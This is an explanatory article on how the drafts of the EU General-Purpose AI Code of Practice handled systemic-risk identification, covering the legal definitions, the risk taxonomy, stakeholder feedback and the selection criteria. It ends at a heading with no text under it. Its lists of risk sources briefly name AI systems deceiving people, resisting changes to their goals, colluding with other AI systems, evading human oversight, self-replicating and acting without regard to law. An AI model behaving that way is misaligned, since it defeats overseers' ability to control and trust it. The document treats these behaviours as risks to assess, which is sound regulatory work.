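# How risk identification changed across the drafts of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, 2024 to 2025

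## What the AI Act asks the Code to identify, and how the Code was drafted

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary EU document that developers of large AI models can sign to show that they comply with part of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts wrote it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, and the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models, organised the work. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, whose developers must manage large-scale risks. They begin with risk identification, deciding which of those risks to analyse.

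The experts rewrote the rules for that decision in each of the Code's four texts. They could do this because the Act does not specify how much of the decision should be made in the Code and how much by the individual company.

### The models and the provider's duty

*Article 3* of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many kinds of product. The language model behind a chatbot is a familiar example. Every provider of such a model, broadly the company that develops it and places it on the EU market, has duties on documentation and copyright. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have considerably more duties. The European Commission explains systemic risk, in its questions and answers on the Act, as large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day or from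 other models with an equivalent impact.

According to *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, a model can fall into this group if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the internal market. The Act also presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, although the European Commission is reviewing this threshold. The experts who wrote the safety chapter assumed that the chapter would bind only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement accompanying the copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, they gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few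 years.

Article 55 sets out the extra duties. Paragraph 1(b) requires the provider to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The wording is broad, since a risk need only be possible and may stem from the model's development, release or use. Paragraph 1 also requires model evaluation, reports to the AI Office on serious incidents, and adequate cybersecurity.

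The duty to assess risks in paragraph 1(b) includes a duty to identify them, because a provider cannot assess a risk it has not identified. The paragraph does not use the word "identify", but the verb appears in the rule on adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It also appears in *Recital 114* (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), which describes the provider's obligations as "aimed at identifying and mitigating those risks".

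### Systemic risk, clause by clause

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk, and a provider deciding whether a risk belongs on its list has to test it against each clause of the definition.

The sentence starts from "a risk", which Article 3(2) defines as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. A severe but unlikely event can therefore be a risk under the Act, as can a milder and more likely one.

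The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. An ability that set a leading model apart in 2024 may be common two years later, so this threshold changes over time. How strictly to read "specific to" was disputed during the drafting.

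The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", and one of the two ways it can do so is "due to their reach", where "their" appears to refer to the models. The Act does not define reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study in a collection that the Commission's Joint Research Centre hosts, proposes measuring it by the number of people who interact directly with a model. The study treats bias as a risk that wide use can make systemic even in a model much less capable than the most advanced ones, which is hard to reconcile with the clause on high-impact capabilities.

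The impact can come from a model's reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Reasonably foreseeable effects count, so a provider identifying risks cannot leave one off its list merely because the harm has not happened yet.

The last requirement is that the effects "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the model's developer through the companies that build the model into their products to the people who use them, so one defect in a model can appear in many products at once. The punctuation makes it somewhat unclear whether this clause qualifies only the negative effects or also impact due to reach.

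*Recital 110* supplies examples. Recitals help to interpret a law but create no duties of their own, and this one describes its examples as an open list. It begins with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then turns to the risks that international work on AI had singled out by the time of the Act:

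- deliberate misuse, and loss of control where a model departs from human intent;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for instance where a model makes a weapon easier to develop;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- the use of tools, up to the control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias and discrimination;
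- disinformation and harm to privacy;
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction across a city, a field of activity or a community.

Recital 110 mixes harms, such as discrimination, with things a model might do that could lead to various harms, such as self-replication. A further passage lists factors that affect systemic risk in general, including the model's autonomy, its access to tools, how its provider releases it and how easily someone can remove its guardrails. Anyone turning the recital into a working list would first have to sort its contents by type.

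### A common taxonomy and an individual duty

The Act gave that sorting to the Code. Under Article 56(2)(c), the AI Office and the Board, a body of member-state representatives, must aim to ensure that codes of practice cover, among other issues, "the identification of the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level", together with their sources "where appropriate". Recital 116 describes the task more plainly as helping to establish "a risk taxonomy". Neither provision explains "type", "nature" or "sources". In the Code, the type of a risk came to mean what the harm is, its nature came to mean attributes such as speed or reversibility, and its sources came to mean whatever gives rise to it. For a large cyberattack, the type would be cyber offence, the nature might include how fast the damage spreads, and one source would be the model's ability to find flaws in software.

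This mandate is in tension with Article 55. The drafters settle one taxonomy for all signatories, but Article 55 requires each provider to assess its own model and does not limit the assessment to a list. If the Code's list were closed, a signatory could follow it faithfully, miss a danger specific to its model, and still be responsible for that danger under Article 55. If the Code had no list, each provider would choose which risks to look for, and would have some reason to choose few because each one adds work. The AI Office would also find it difficult to compare providers' assessments.

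The drafters acknowledged the gap in the preamble to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), where signatories recognise that the absence of a specific commitment does not absolve them of responsibility for systemic risks "as they emerge". The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025), keeps the point and brings the wording closer to Article 55, with a responsibility "to assess and mitigate systemic risks". The final text requires signatories to treat certain named risks as systemic and to follow a process to find any others that stem from their models. The division between named risks and those left for signatories to find changed from draft to draft.

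### Why a missed risk escapes the later steps

Identification is the first of four steps in the final text's full risk assessment. The signatory identifies the systemic risks that stem from its model, analyses each one and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it puts safety or security mitigations in place and begins again with identification. It must go through this process at least once before placing the model on the market.

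The later steps cover only the risks identified in the first. The *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to analyse "each identified systemic risk" by gathering information, testing the model, working out how the harm could come about and estimating its probability and severity. They must also decide whether each identified risk is acceptable, normally by defining tiers, which are measurable levels of capability that indicate how serious the risk has become. If a provider leaves a risk to privacy off its list, it writes no scenario for that risk, runs no test aimed at it and sets no tier. The risk is then never judged unacceptable, so the provider is not required to mitigate it. A mistake in the analysis is easier to catch, because the AI Office can question a written estimate. This filtering was explicit in the third draft, under which signatories were to select risks "significant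 enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation".

The final text contains some safeguards against an incomplete list. Signatories run lighter tests throughout the model's life, monitor it after release and take account of serious incidents, and they may have to widen the assessment or repeat it in full depending on the results. Their evaluations must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. These provisions arguably help less than they seem to, because the chapter places both the monitoring and the open-ended testing within the analysis of risks that the signatory has already identified, and a serious incident reveals a new risk only after something has gone wrong.

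### Who wrote the Code, and when

EU product law usually relies on harmonised standards, which are technical rules from the European standardisation bodies. A company that follows them gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume its product complies with the law unless someone shows otherwise. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), explains why legislators chose a code of practice for general-purpose AI models instead. Safety practice for advanced AI was young, few companies had the necessary expertise, and the obligations were to apply within 12 months of the Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024, so standards would have come too late. Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for a code.

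According to CSIS, the AI Office at first leaned towards drafting the Code in private and opened the process after public and political pressure. Its initial consultation closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online plenary that launched the drafting on 30 September, according to the European Commission. By CSIS's figures, more than two-thirds of them were individual experts and academics, 21 per cent came from industry and 4 per cent from model providers, though providers also had separate workshops with the drafters.

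The Chairs wrote the drafts with comments from the participants. They were 13 independent experts whom the AI Office appointed as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the group on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, which handled risk identification, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs. Yoshua Bengio's group covered technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake's covered governance. The AI Office provided organisational support and legal advice.

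The drafting rounds were short, with less than four weeks for comments on each draft. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) announced the first draft on 14 November and invited comments by 28 November. The Chairs received 354 written submissions and published the second draft on 19 December, three weeks after the deadline. That draft was open for comment until 15 January 2025 and drew 336 submissions. The third draft followed on 11 March, with comments due by 30 March.

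The Chairs cautioned readers of the second draft, published in December 2024, that they had had little time since the first round of feedback and that a passage might be unchanged only because they had not yet reached it. If a risk from the first draft remained in the second, that is therefore weak evidence that anyone had decided to keep it.

There appears to be no public count of responses to the third draft alone. When the process ended, the organisers reported more than 1,600 responses across the three drafts. Subtracting the 690 for the first two would leave over 900 for the third, or nearer 500 if the total also includes the opening consultation.

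In its March 2025 announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the Commission still expected a final text in May. The final text came out on 10 July (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025), almost ten weeks late and 23 days before the obligations began to apply. The Chairs had little time left, because Article 56 would have allowed the Commission to lay down common rules itself if the Code had not been finished by 2 August.

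### Legal status

Signing the Code is voluntary. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". It must still assess systemic risks, but it does not have to follow the Code's lists.

*Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took part in the drafting, reports that the Board and the Commission approved the Code in the week before 2 August 2025. Approval did not make the Code a safe harbour, and the second and third drafts both state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". CSIS had expected something close to a presumption of conformity, because Article 56 originally allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout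 the Union. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, removed that power. According to its recital 41 in the EUR-Lex text, codes of practice have only "limited legal effect" and do not provide a presumption of conformity. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations and publishes the result.

Enforcement starts later than the obligations. According to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the AI Office has enforcement powers over new models from August 2026 and over older ones a year later.

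The risk lists changed in content and also moved within the Code. They began as a separate taxonomy and ended up in an appendix to the provision on risk identification.

| Text | Date | Relevant provision | Where the risk lists stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Taxonomy of systemic risks | In the taxonomy, ahead of the rules on risk assessment |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Commitment 3 (Taxonomy) and Commitment 7 (Risk identification) | In Commitment 3 |
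| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Commitment II.3 (Systemic risk identification) | In Appendix 1 to the Safety and Security section |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Commitment 2 (Systemic risk identification) | In Appendix 1 to the Safety and Security chapter: types of risk in 1.1, compulsory list in 1.4 |

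## The taxonomy of the first draft, November 2024

The taxonomy fills three pages of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The Chairs gave it its own section with a single provision, Measure 6. Signatories would commit "to draw from the elements of this taxonomy" when assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Measure 6 follows the wording of the Act and has three parts, on the types, nature and sources of systemic risks.

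### The three parts of Measure 6

Signatories "will treat" six types of risk as systemic:

- cyber offence, meaning risks from offensive capabilities such as finding or exploiting vulnerabilities;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, where science with both peaceful and military uses helps someone to develop, acquire or use a weapon;
- loss of control, described only as "issues related to the inability to control" powerful autonomous models;
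- automated use of models for AI research and development, which could greatly speed up AI development and make its results unpredictable;
- persuasion and manipulation on a large scale, including disinformation, with election interference and loss of trust in the media among the examples;
- large-scale discrimination, limited to illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies.

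Only the last two entries in the taxonomy make large scale a condition. The entry on cyber offence, read alone, would cover a model that helps someone find a minor flaw in one program. A recital probably excludes such cases, because under it signatories in doubt are to interpret the taxonomy in light of each risk's severity and probability and the Act's definition of systemic risk.

The second part covers the nature of a risk, which the Chairs defined as the "key attributes" that influence how a provider may assess and mitigate it. They listed eight dimensions, with possible values for each.

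| Dimension | Values given in the first draft |
|---|---|
| Origin | Model capabilities; model distribution |
| Actors driving the risk | State; group; individual; autonomous AI agent; none |
| Intent | Intentional; unintentional, including misalignment |
| Novelty | Precedented; unprecedented |
| Probability-severity ratio | Low impact and high probability; high impact and low probability; high expected impact |
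| Velocity | Gradual; sudden; continuously changing |
| Visibility | Overt; covert |
| Course of events | Linear; recursive (feedback loops); compound; cascading (chain reactions) |

A provider can use the dimensions to describe a risk and plan its tests, but not to determine whether the risk is systemic, because any risk can be described this way. If a recruitment tool built on a general-purpose model marks down applicants from one region, the risk is unintentional, gradual and covert. A sudden attack on a power grid would have different values in almost every row of the table, but would fit it equally well. In the second draft, the Chairs turned some of these attributes, such as high velocity, into considerations for identifying systemic risks.

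The third part lists sources of risk, which are elements that "alone or in combination give rise to risks", in three groups. "Dangerous model capabilities" include offensive cyber and CBRN capabilities, autonomy, self-replication, persuasion and deception, long-horizon planning, and situational awareness, which roughly means a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. "Dangerous model propensities" are things a model tends to do, such as deceiving people, showing bias, confabulating (presenting invented material as fact), resisting changes to its goals, or colluding with other AI systems. "Model affordances and socio-technical context" covers the circumstances in which people use the model, such as its access to tools, how easily someone can remove its guardrails, the number of its users, and the balance between attackers and defenders.

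The same subject can appear under both types and sources. For example, the draft lists discrimination as a type and bias as a source. The distinction between a harm and its cause works less well for automated AI research, which is listed as a type but is an activity that might not cause harm.

### Whether a signatory could drop a listed risk

The first draft sets out the duty to identify risks in three sentences. Under Measure 8, signatories commit to "continuously and thoroughly identifying systemic risks" that may stem from the model. Under its one Sub-Measure, 8.1, they will "determine and specify the systemic risks that are particularly relevant" to the model's proposed development, release or use. To do so, they "will use" the listed risks, "may consider" additional ones, and may also refer to other elements of the taxonomy.

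These provisions leave it unclear whether every signatory had to assess all six risks. On a permissive reading, a signatory could leave some out. The phrase "particularly relevant" implies that some systemic risks matter less for a given model. Measure 6 is compatible with this reading, because a signatory can accept that a kind of risk is systemic without accepting that its own model poses it. For example, a provider whose model had learned almost no chemistry or biology could, on this reading, treat CBRN risks as systemic in general but not assess them for that model.

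On a strict reading, all six were compulsory. Signatories "will use" the listed risks but only "may consider" others, which suggests that only the others were optional. To "determine and specify" a listed risk would then mean working out what form it takes for the model, such as the kinds of cyberattack the model could assist. A recital supports this reading. When in doubt, Signatories are to interpret the measures in light of the "effective assessment and mitigation of systemic risks", and dropping a named risk before analysing it would serve that aim badly.

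The permissive reading fits the wording of Sub-Measure 8.1 better, because "particularly relevant" would add little under the strict one. The permissive reading would also have given signatories considerable freedom. They would have judged relevance before doing the analysis that might prove them wrong, and Sub-Measure 8.1 did not require them to give reasons.

Readers at the time did not settle whether providers had to include the named risks in risk identification. *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a client note by the law firm Latham & Watkins, said that providers "must draw from" the taxonomy but were "encouraged" to assess the six risks continuously, which is weaker than the commitment in Measure 8. CDT Europe (2024), a Brussels organisation that works on human rights in technology policy, assumed that the Code would require providers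 to prioritise the risks it named. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Chairs removed most of the doubt by adding a commitment to include the named risks.

### An open list with no method for extending it

The taxonomy in Measure 6 was only partly fixed, though it can look entirely fixed beside the step-by-step process of the final text. Its six types of systemic risk were the same for every signatory, and none could decide that cyber offence, for example, was not one. But in a recital, signatories recognised that the taxonomy was "non-exhaustive" and would change with science and society, and a sentence below the six types allowed them to identify further risks.

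The Chairs had not yet written a method for identifying systemic risks beyond the six listed. Neither Measure 6 nor Sub-Measure 8.1 sets out what makes an unlisted risk systemic, what evidence a signatory should examine or when it should look for such risks. A provider could have tested candidate risks against the Act's definition, but largely on its own initiative, because both provisions use "may". However, the word "thoroughly" in Measure 8 arguably called for some search beyond the six.

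The list in the Code itself had no updating procedure either. The Chairs said a later draft would include a section on reviewing and updating the Code. ALLAI (2024), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, asked how the AI Office would keep the taxonomy current when technology and society had changed so much in the previous three months. It proposed a forecasting method for revising the list.

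### The three open questions

The Chairs acknowledged that the draft lacked criteria for deciding whether a risk is systemic. In a box below the six types, they asked which considerations or criteria should apply, which risks they should then add to the main taxonomy as a priority, and how the taxonomy should address AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery.

The order of the first two questions is odd because the draft already listed six risks, and one would expect the criteria to come before the list. The Chairs probably had some criteria in mind. In the second draft, they added a set of considerations "that we used to create this taxonomy". If they had also used these considerations for the first draft, respondents in November were commenting on a selection without seeing the reasons for it.

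The third question was the only one about particular harms. CSIS noted that both topics were extremely sensitive and prominent in public debate, and that generative AI had made the problems worse. The Chairs may have asked about these harms instead of adding them to the list because systemic risk is defined as "specific to" high-impact capabilities. The damage is serious and well documented, but less advanced models can also produce abusive images, so the risk is hard to fit under that definition.

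The feedback form, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), repeated the three questions and limited each answer to 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, compared with 2,000 characters for open questions on transparency and copyright. Respondents could also attach documents and rate Measure 6 and each of its parts on a four-step scale from removing it entirely to "close to where it needs to be". The AI Office promised to keep the responses confidential, so outsiders can read only those that respondents chose to publish.

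### What respondents asked for

Four published responses about the taxonomy came from Hugging Face, CDT Europe, ALLAI and a policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. None of these organisations develops the kind of leading model that the Chairs had in mind, so their responses are a poor guide to what the largest providers wanted.

The broadest criticism was that the list favoured speculative dangers over harms for which evidence already existed. CDT Europe objected that cyber offence and CBRN risks stood at the top without clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger from existing technology. It found loss of control too vague to evaluate. Discrimination came last in spite of extensive research on bias in existing models. CDT Europe worried that providers with limited resources would spend them on the wrong risks,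 and it made four requests:

- widen the entry on discrimination by removing the words "large-scale" and "illegal";
- add child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery;
- add invasions of privacy and mass surveillance;
- order the list from the least to the most speculative risk, or make clear that the order has no meaning.

CDT Europe also wanted the list to remain non-exhaustive and its definitions to be narrower, because broad terms such as "disinformation" could lead providers to suppress legitimate speech. To support its claim that evidence on cyber and biological risks was lacking, it cited two publications from 2024, both on open-weight models. The argument therefore concerned the models of that period, and it weakens if later models prove more capable.

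Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, went further in *EU AI Act* (2024). It called Measure 6 its main concern and asked the Chairs to reconsider the whole approach. In its view, the taxonomy almost entirely missed the most likely route to large-scale harm, which is careless commercial deployment of immature models. Its example was a global outage like the one caused by the security company CrowdStrike, but resulting from a failure in AI-written code. It proposed replacing the list with three categories: inappropriate deployment in critical settings, information security problems that come with scale, and a drastic increase in the scale of abuse.

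Hugging Face also suggested that the Chairs chose the six risks because several large developers had already published safety frameworks on them and would probably agree to a Code built around the same list. This is an inference about the Chairs' motives, and most of the six risks also appear in Recital 110 of the Act. Hugging Face wanted independent researchers, perhaps coordinated by the AI Office's scientific panel, to define the risks first, with developers supplying the information the researchers needed.

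The entry on automated AI research drew two objections. Hugging Face argued that it was "not in itself a risk or even a hazard" and could at best be a factor in other risks. In its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee asked the Chairs to remove the entry, arguing that faster AI development should not count as a harm to European science. Hugging Face's objection is stronger because it applies the drafters' own distinction between types and sources, while the committee did not address the worry about unpredictable results.

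The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee also thought "long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategising" too generic for a list of dangerous capabilities, since companies routinely use machine learning to forecast demand. It asked the Chairs to specify when such abilities become dangerous. It disagreed with Hugging Face on scope. Hugging Face thought most of the harm would arise during deployment, while the committee wanted the Code to cover only the development and release of models, or else to extend explicitly to deployment and bring more deployers into the working groups.

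ALLAI wanted a longer list. It asked for seven additions:

- displacement of workers and loss of skills;
- concentration and homogeneity of models;
- environmental impact;
- large-scale unfair competition;
- providers that become "too big to fail";
- people's loss of control over their own choices;
- wide-ranging effects on any fundamental right.

ALLAI also wanted the taxonomy to list concentration and homogeneity as sources of systemic risk, because a few widely used models could pass the same error on to many applications. It asked for Measure 8 to include channels for the public to report possible systemic risks, such as a chatbot becoming unexpectedly persuasive.

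CSIS judged the taxonomy more favourably, calling the section brief but valuable as a first attempt to separate the elements of systemic risk. It noted that there were already hints of them in Recital 110.

The respondents' later comments on the results were mixed. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee said in its reply to the second draft that eight of its twelve recommendations had been integrated. Hugging Face still objected to "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" in its comment on the third draft, *EU AI Act* (2025).

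### The list of sources after the first draft

The first draft barely mentioned the sources of risk in its identification duty, but gave them an important role in Measure 9. Signatories would map capabilities, propensities and other sources to the risks they had identified. They would then sort the sources themselves into tiers of severity, as if a capability were itself a risk, with at least one tier at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards.

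The Chairs corrected this in the second draft by dropping the word "dangerous" from the headings and explaining that capabilities "are not risks in themselves" but matter for risk analysis. They had already acknowledged in the first draft that many of the capabilities are useful, and they now added that a model may have them without posing systemic risk. This partly answered the ACM committee's concern about forecasting, although long-horizon planning stayed on the list. Tiers now applied to each identified risk, and signatories could define the tiers by capability, by harmful scenario or in other terms.

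The second draft no longer listed automated AI research as a separate risk. It became a capability on the list of sources and an example under the risk of losing human oversight. In the final text, as published by the Future of Life Institute, it is again a capability, and the entry on loss of control mentions models that autonomously create or improve AI. This treatment fits Hugging Face's argument. The ACM committee got only part of its request, because providers still have to take automated AI research into account.

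In a box in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the criteria and the lists of risks might belong in its own guidelines, because systemic risk must have one meaning for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code. It did not suggest this for the list of sources of risk, about which it seems to have had no doubts. In the end, all of these lists remained in the Code.

| | First draft | Second draft | Final text |
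|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 6 entries | 7 entries | 14 entries |
| Propensities | 7 entries | 9 entries | 10 entries |
| Affordances and context | 12 entries | 13 entries | 13 entries |
| Main use of the list | Risk analysis | Risk analysis | Risk identification |
| What the tiers grade | The sources | Each identified risk | Each identified risk |

The counts overstate the growth in capabilities, because the Chairs split some entries and moved others. Autonomy and the ability to learn new tasks shared an entry in the first draft but have separate entries in the final text. The Chairs also moved the ability to process several kinds of data, such as text and images, from the affordances to the capabilities. The real additions include capabilities to evade human oversight and capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights. "Lawlessness" was added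 to the propensities, meaning that a model acts without reasonable regard to legal duties or to other people's legally protected interests. ALLAI's request on the concentration and homogeneity of models did not lead to a separate entry.

The Chairs listed deception as both a capability and a propensity in the first draft. They kept only the propensity in the second, and the final text restored the capability alongside a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. The distinction affects testing because an evaluator can test for the capability by instructing a model to deceive, but has to observe the model without such instructions to test for the propensity.

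Under the final text, signatories also use the sources during identification, to analyse candidate risks before deciding which are systemic. The list of sources is explicitly non-exhaustive. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for changes in the sources, for instance if the model becomes more capable after the assessment.

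## The criteria for calling a risk systemic

In the first draft, the Chairs asked respondents which criteria should determine whether a risk is systemic. They published their own criteria five weeks later, in Section 3.1 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The section lists three groups of considerations that the Chairs had used to choose the five risks on the compulsory list, so that signatories could use them to find other systemic risks.

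### Legal conditions and drafting choices

The first group repeats most of the definition in Article 3(65) of the AI Act: the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact, through either its reach or actual or foreseeable harm. These conditions are set by law, so a code of practice cannot waive them. The Chairs left out the condition that the effects can spread at scale across the value chain, and shortened "significant impact on the Union market" to "significant impact". These omissions probably mattered little, because under a recital signatories were to interpret the taxonomy in light of the full definition when in doubt.

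The second group concerns the nature of a risk:

- high velocity, where harm arrives faster than existing safeguards and decision-makers can respond;
- compounding or cascading effects, which can pass through several layers of systems or of society;
- irreversibility, where the harm is impossible or very difficult to undo;
- asymmetric impact, where a few people or a few events can do significant damage.

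None of these criteria is in Article 3(65). Under the Act, the Code should cover the nature of systemic risks, so the Chairs had a mandate to describe such attributes, but they chose to use them as criteria. They adapted the first two from the first draft, which described risks as gradual or sudden and linear or cascading, without giving either value more weight. In the second draft, only the sudden and cascading values counted as criteria. This favours catastrophes over slow harms. A gradual decline in the quality of medical advice, for example, could damage public health across the Union without being sudden or caused by a few people.

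Research on systemic risk in other fields supports part of the Chairs' selection. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) draws on finance, climate change and cybersecurity to propose four criteria for AI: the scale of the damage, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, potential irreversibility, and interconnections that let effects cascade. The Chairs' list also has irreversibility and cascading effects. It includes speed and asymmetry, which are not among the paper's four criteria, and has no counterpart to collective harm.

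The third group consists of "practice-oriented" considerations. The Chairs asked whether major international frameworks sufficiently recognise the risk, whether model providers can meaningfully assess it, and whether existing work has shown that aspects of it can be assessed. The last two are drafting choices, but the first has some basis in the Act, because Article 56 requires codes of practice to take international approaches into account.

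### Risks that nobody can yet measure

The Act's definition covers foreseeable harm even if no one can measure it, so a criterion about measurement could exclude a risk that the law includes. Of the two considerations on assessment, the one on established practice is stricter because it requires existing work by providers, scientists or others. The one on providers requires only that methods "exist or can reasonably be developed", so a new risk can still meet it.

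That second requirement can become circular. The second draft lists poor coordination between AI models as a possible source of risk. If nobody has yet studied how trading agents built on different companies' models might destabilise a market together, that risk would fail the requirement for established practice and stay off the list. No signatory would then have to study it, so it could fail again at the next review for the same reason. However, in a recital of the same draft, signatories recognise the precautionary principle, especially where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, and take current trends in research and adoption into account when they identify risks.

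The practical considerations are easier to defend for the compulsory list than for the search for further risks. The second draft required signatories to define an unacceptable level for every risk they identified, which would be hard to do for a risk that nobody knows how to assess. But the search is meant to find risks missing from the list, so a lack of earlier studies is a poor reason to stop looking. The Chairs used the same considerations for both tasks. They also did not say whether a risk had to satisfy all of them, so a signatory could have counted established practice in favour of calling a risk systemic without requiring it.

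The wording lends some support to Hugging Face's suspicion that the first list followed the developers' own safety frameworks, because providers' earlier work on a risk counted towards calling it systemic. But work by independent scientists counted equally.

The Chairs dropped the practical group of considerations in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They explained that these considerations might change and might depend on each signatory's circumstances, and did not mention risks that are hard to measure. Measurement still matters later, when signatories set acceptance criteria. Under the final text, they must define measurable tiers for every risk on the compulsory list, but may use different criteria for other systemic risks if tiers are unsuitable. A risk that is hard to measure can therefore be systemic, though it would be poorly suited to the compulsory list.

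### Whether signatories had to use the criteria

The second draft is inconsistent about whether signatories must use the considerations. Under Section 3.1, signatories "are encouraged to use" them to identify further risks, but under Commitment 7, on risk identification, they commit to "referring to and using" them for the same purpose. A signatory that looked for further risks without considering velocity or irreversibility would comply with Section 3.1 but breach Commitment 7.

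The stricter version is probably the better reading because, under a recital, signatories are to interpret every commitment in the way that ensures the most effective assessment of systemic risks. The mismatch was probably an oversight, since the Chairs had warned that they had focused on refining individual commitments and had not made all the parts consistent. In the third draft, signatories take the considerations into account "as appropriate", while in the final text, analysing the nature of a risk is a step in the selection process.

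### The guidelines that did not follow

In the information box above Section 3.1, the AI Office suggested that some of the section's considerations "might ultimately be better placed" in its own guidelines, because the definition of systemic risk also applies to non-signatories. This concern was reasonable, because if only the Code explained the definition, a signatory and a non-signatory could apply different criteria to the same risk in similar models.

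The idea seems to have lapsed. The taxonomy in the third draft has no such box, and the guidance that the AI Office was planning by then was on other subjects. *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, a note on the third draft by the law firm Slaughter and May, lists the guidance's expected subjects as the definition of general-purpose models, companies that modify someone else's model, open-source exemptions and the transition period for older models. Meanwhile, according to the European Commission, the AI Office was clarifying the rules through its questions and answers.

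The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025, eight days after the final text of the Code. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, their core topics include the definition of a general-purpose model, placing a model on the market and the open-source exemptions. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* notes that the Commission chose not to give an exhaustive list or method for determining a model's systemic risk.

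The criteria therefore stayed in a voluntary code, and a provider that does not sign it has to work from Article 3(65) itself. The Commission could still fill this gap. In *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the guidelines with an earlier working paper, Orrick expects the guidelines to evolve. Under a recital in the code's final text, signatories are also to interpret the safety chapter together with any AI Office guidance.

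### Essential and contributing characteristics

In the third draft, the Chairs moved the criteria to an appendix on the "nature of systemic risks". The appendix lists six: the four attributes from the second draft, significant impact, and being "specific to advanced capabilities". It gives all six the same status, but Measure II.3.1 in effect makes specificity a requirement and the other five considerations, because signatories select further risks "provided that they are specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model.

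Appendix 1.2 of the final text, as published by the Future of Life Institute, makes the ranking of the criteria explicit. It lists three "essential characteristics", all from Article 3(65), and six "contributing characteristics".

| Criterion | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Consideration | Consideration, and a condition for selecting further risks | Essential |
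| Significant impact | Consideration | Consideration | Essential |
| Can spread at scale across the value chain | Absent | Absent | Essential |
| Increases with capabilities or may emerge at their frontier | Absent | Absent | Contributing |
| Depends on reach | One of two routes to significant impact | Absent | Contributing |
| High velocity; compounding or cascading; hard to reverse; asymmetric | Considerations | Considerations | Contributing |
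| Recognised internationally; assessable by providers; established practice | Considerations | Absent | Absent |

This arrangement follows the Act more closely than the earlier ones. The Chairs restored the clause on the value chain and the reference to the Union market, and the attributes they had chosen themselves no longer determine whether a risk is systemic. A risk that lacks any of the three essential characteristics is not systemic, even if it is fast, irreversible and cascading, and one that has all three can be systemic even if it is slow and reversible. The appendix does not state how many contributing characteristics a risk needs, or whether it needs any. They seem most useful in borderline cases, such as when a signatory is unsure whether an impact is significant.

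Whether a risk counts as systemic now depends almost entirely on the first essential characteristic, that the risk is "specific to high-impact capabilities". The appendix refers to Articles 3(64) and 3(65) for the meaning of that phrase and gives no further explanation.

### The argument over "specific to"

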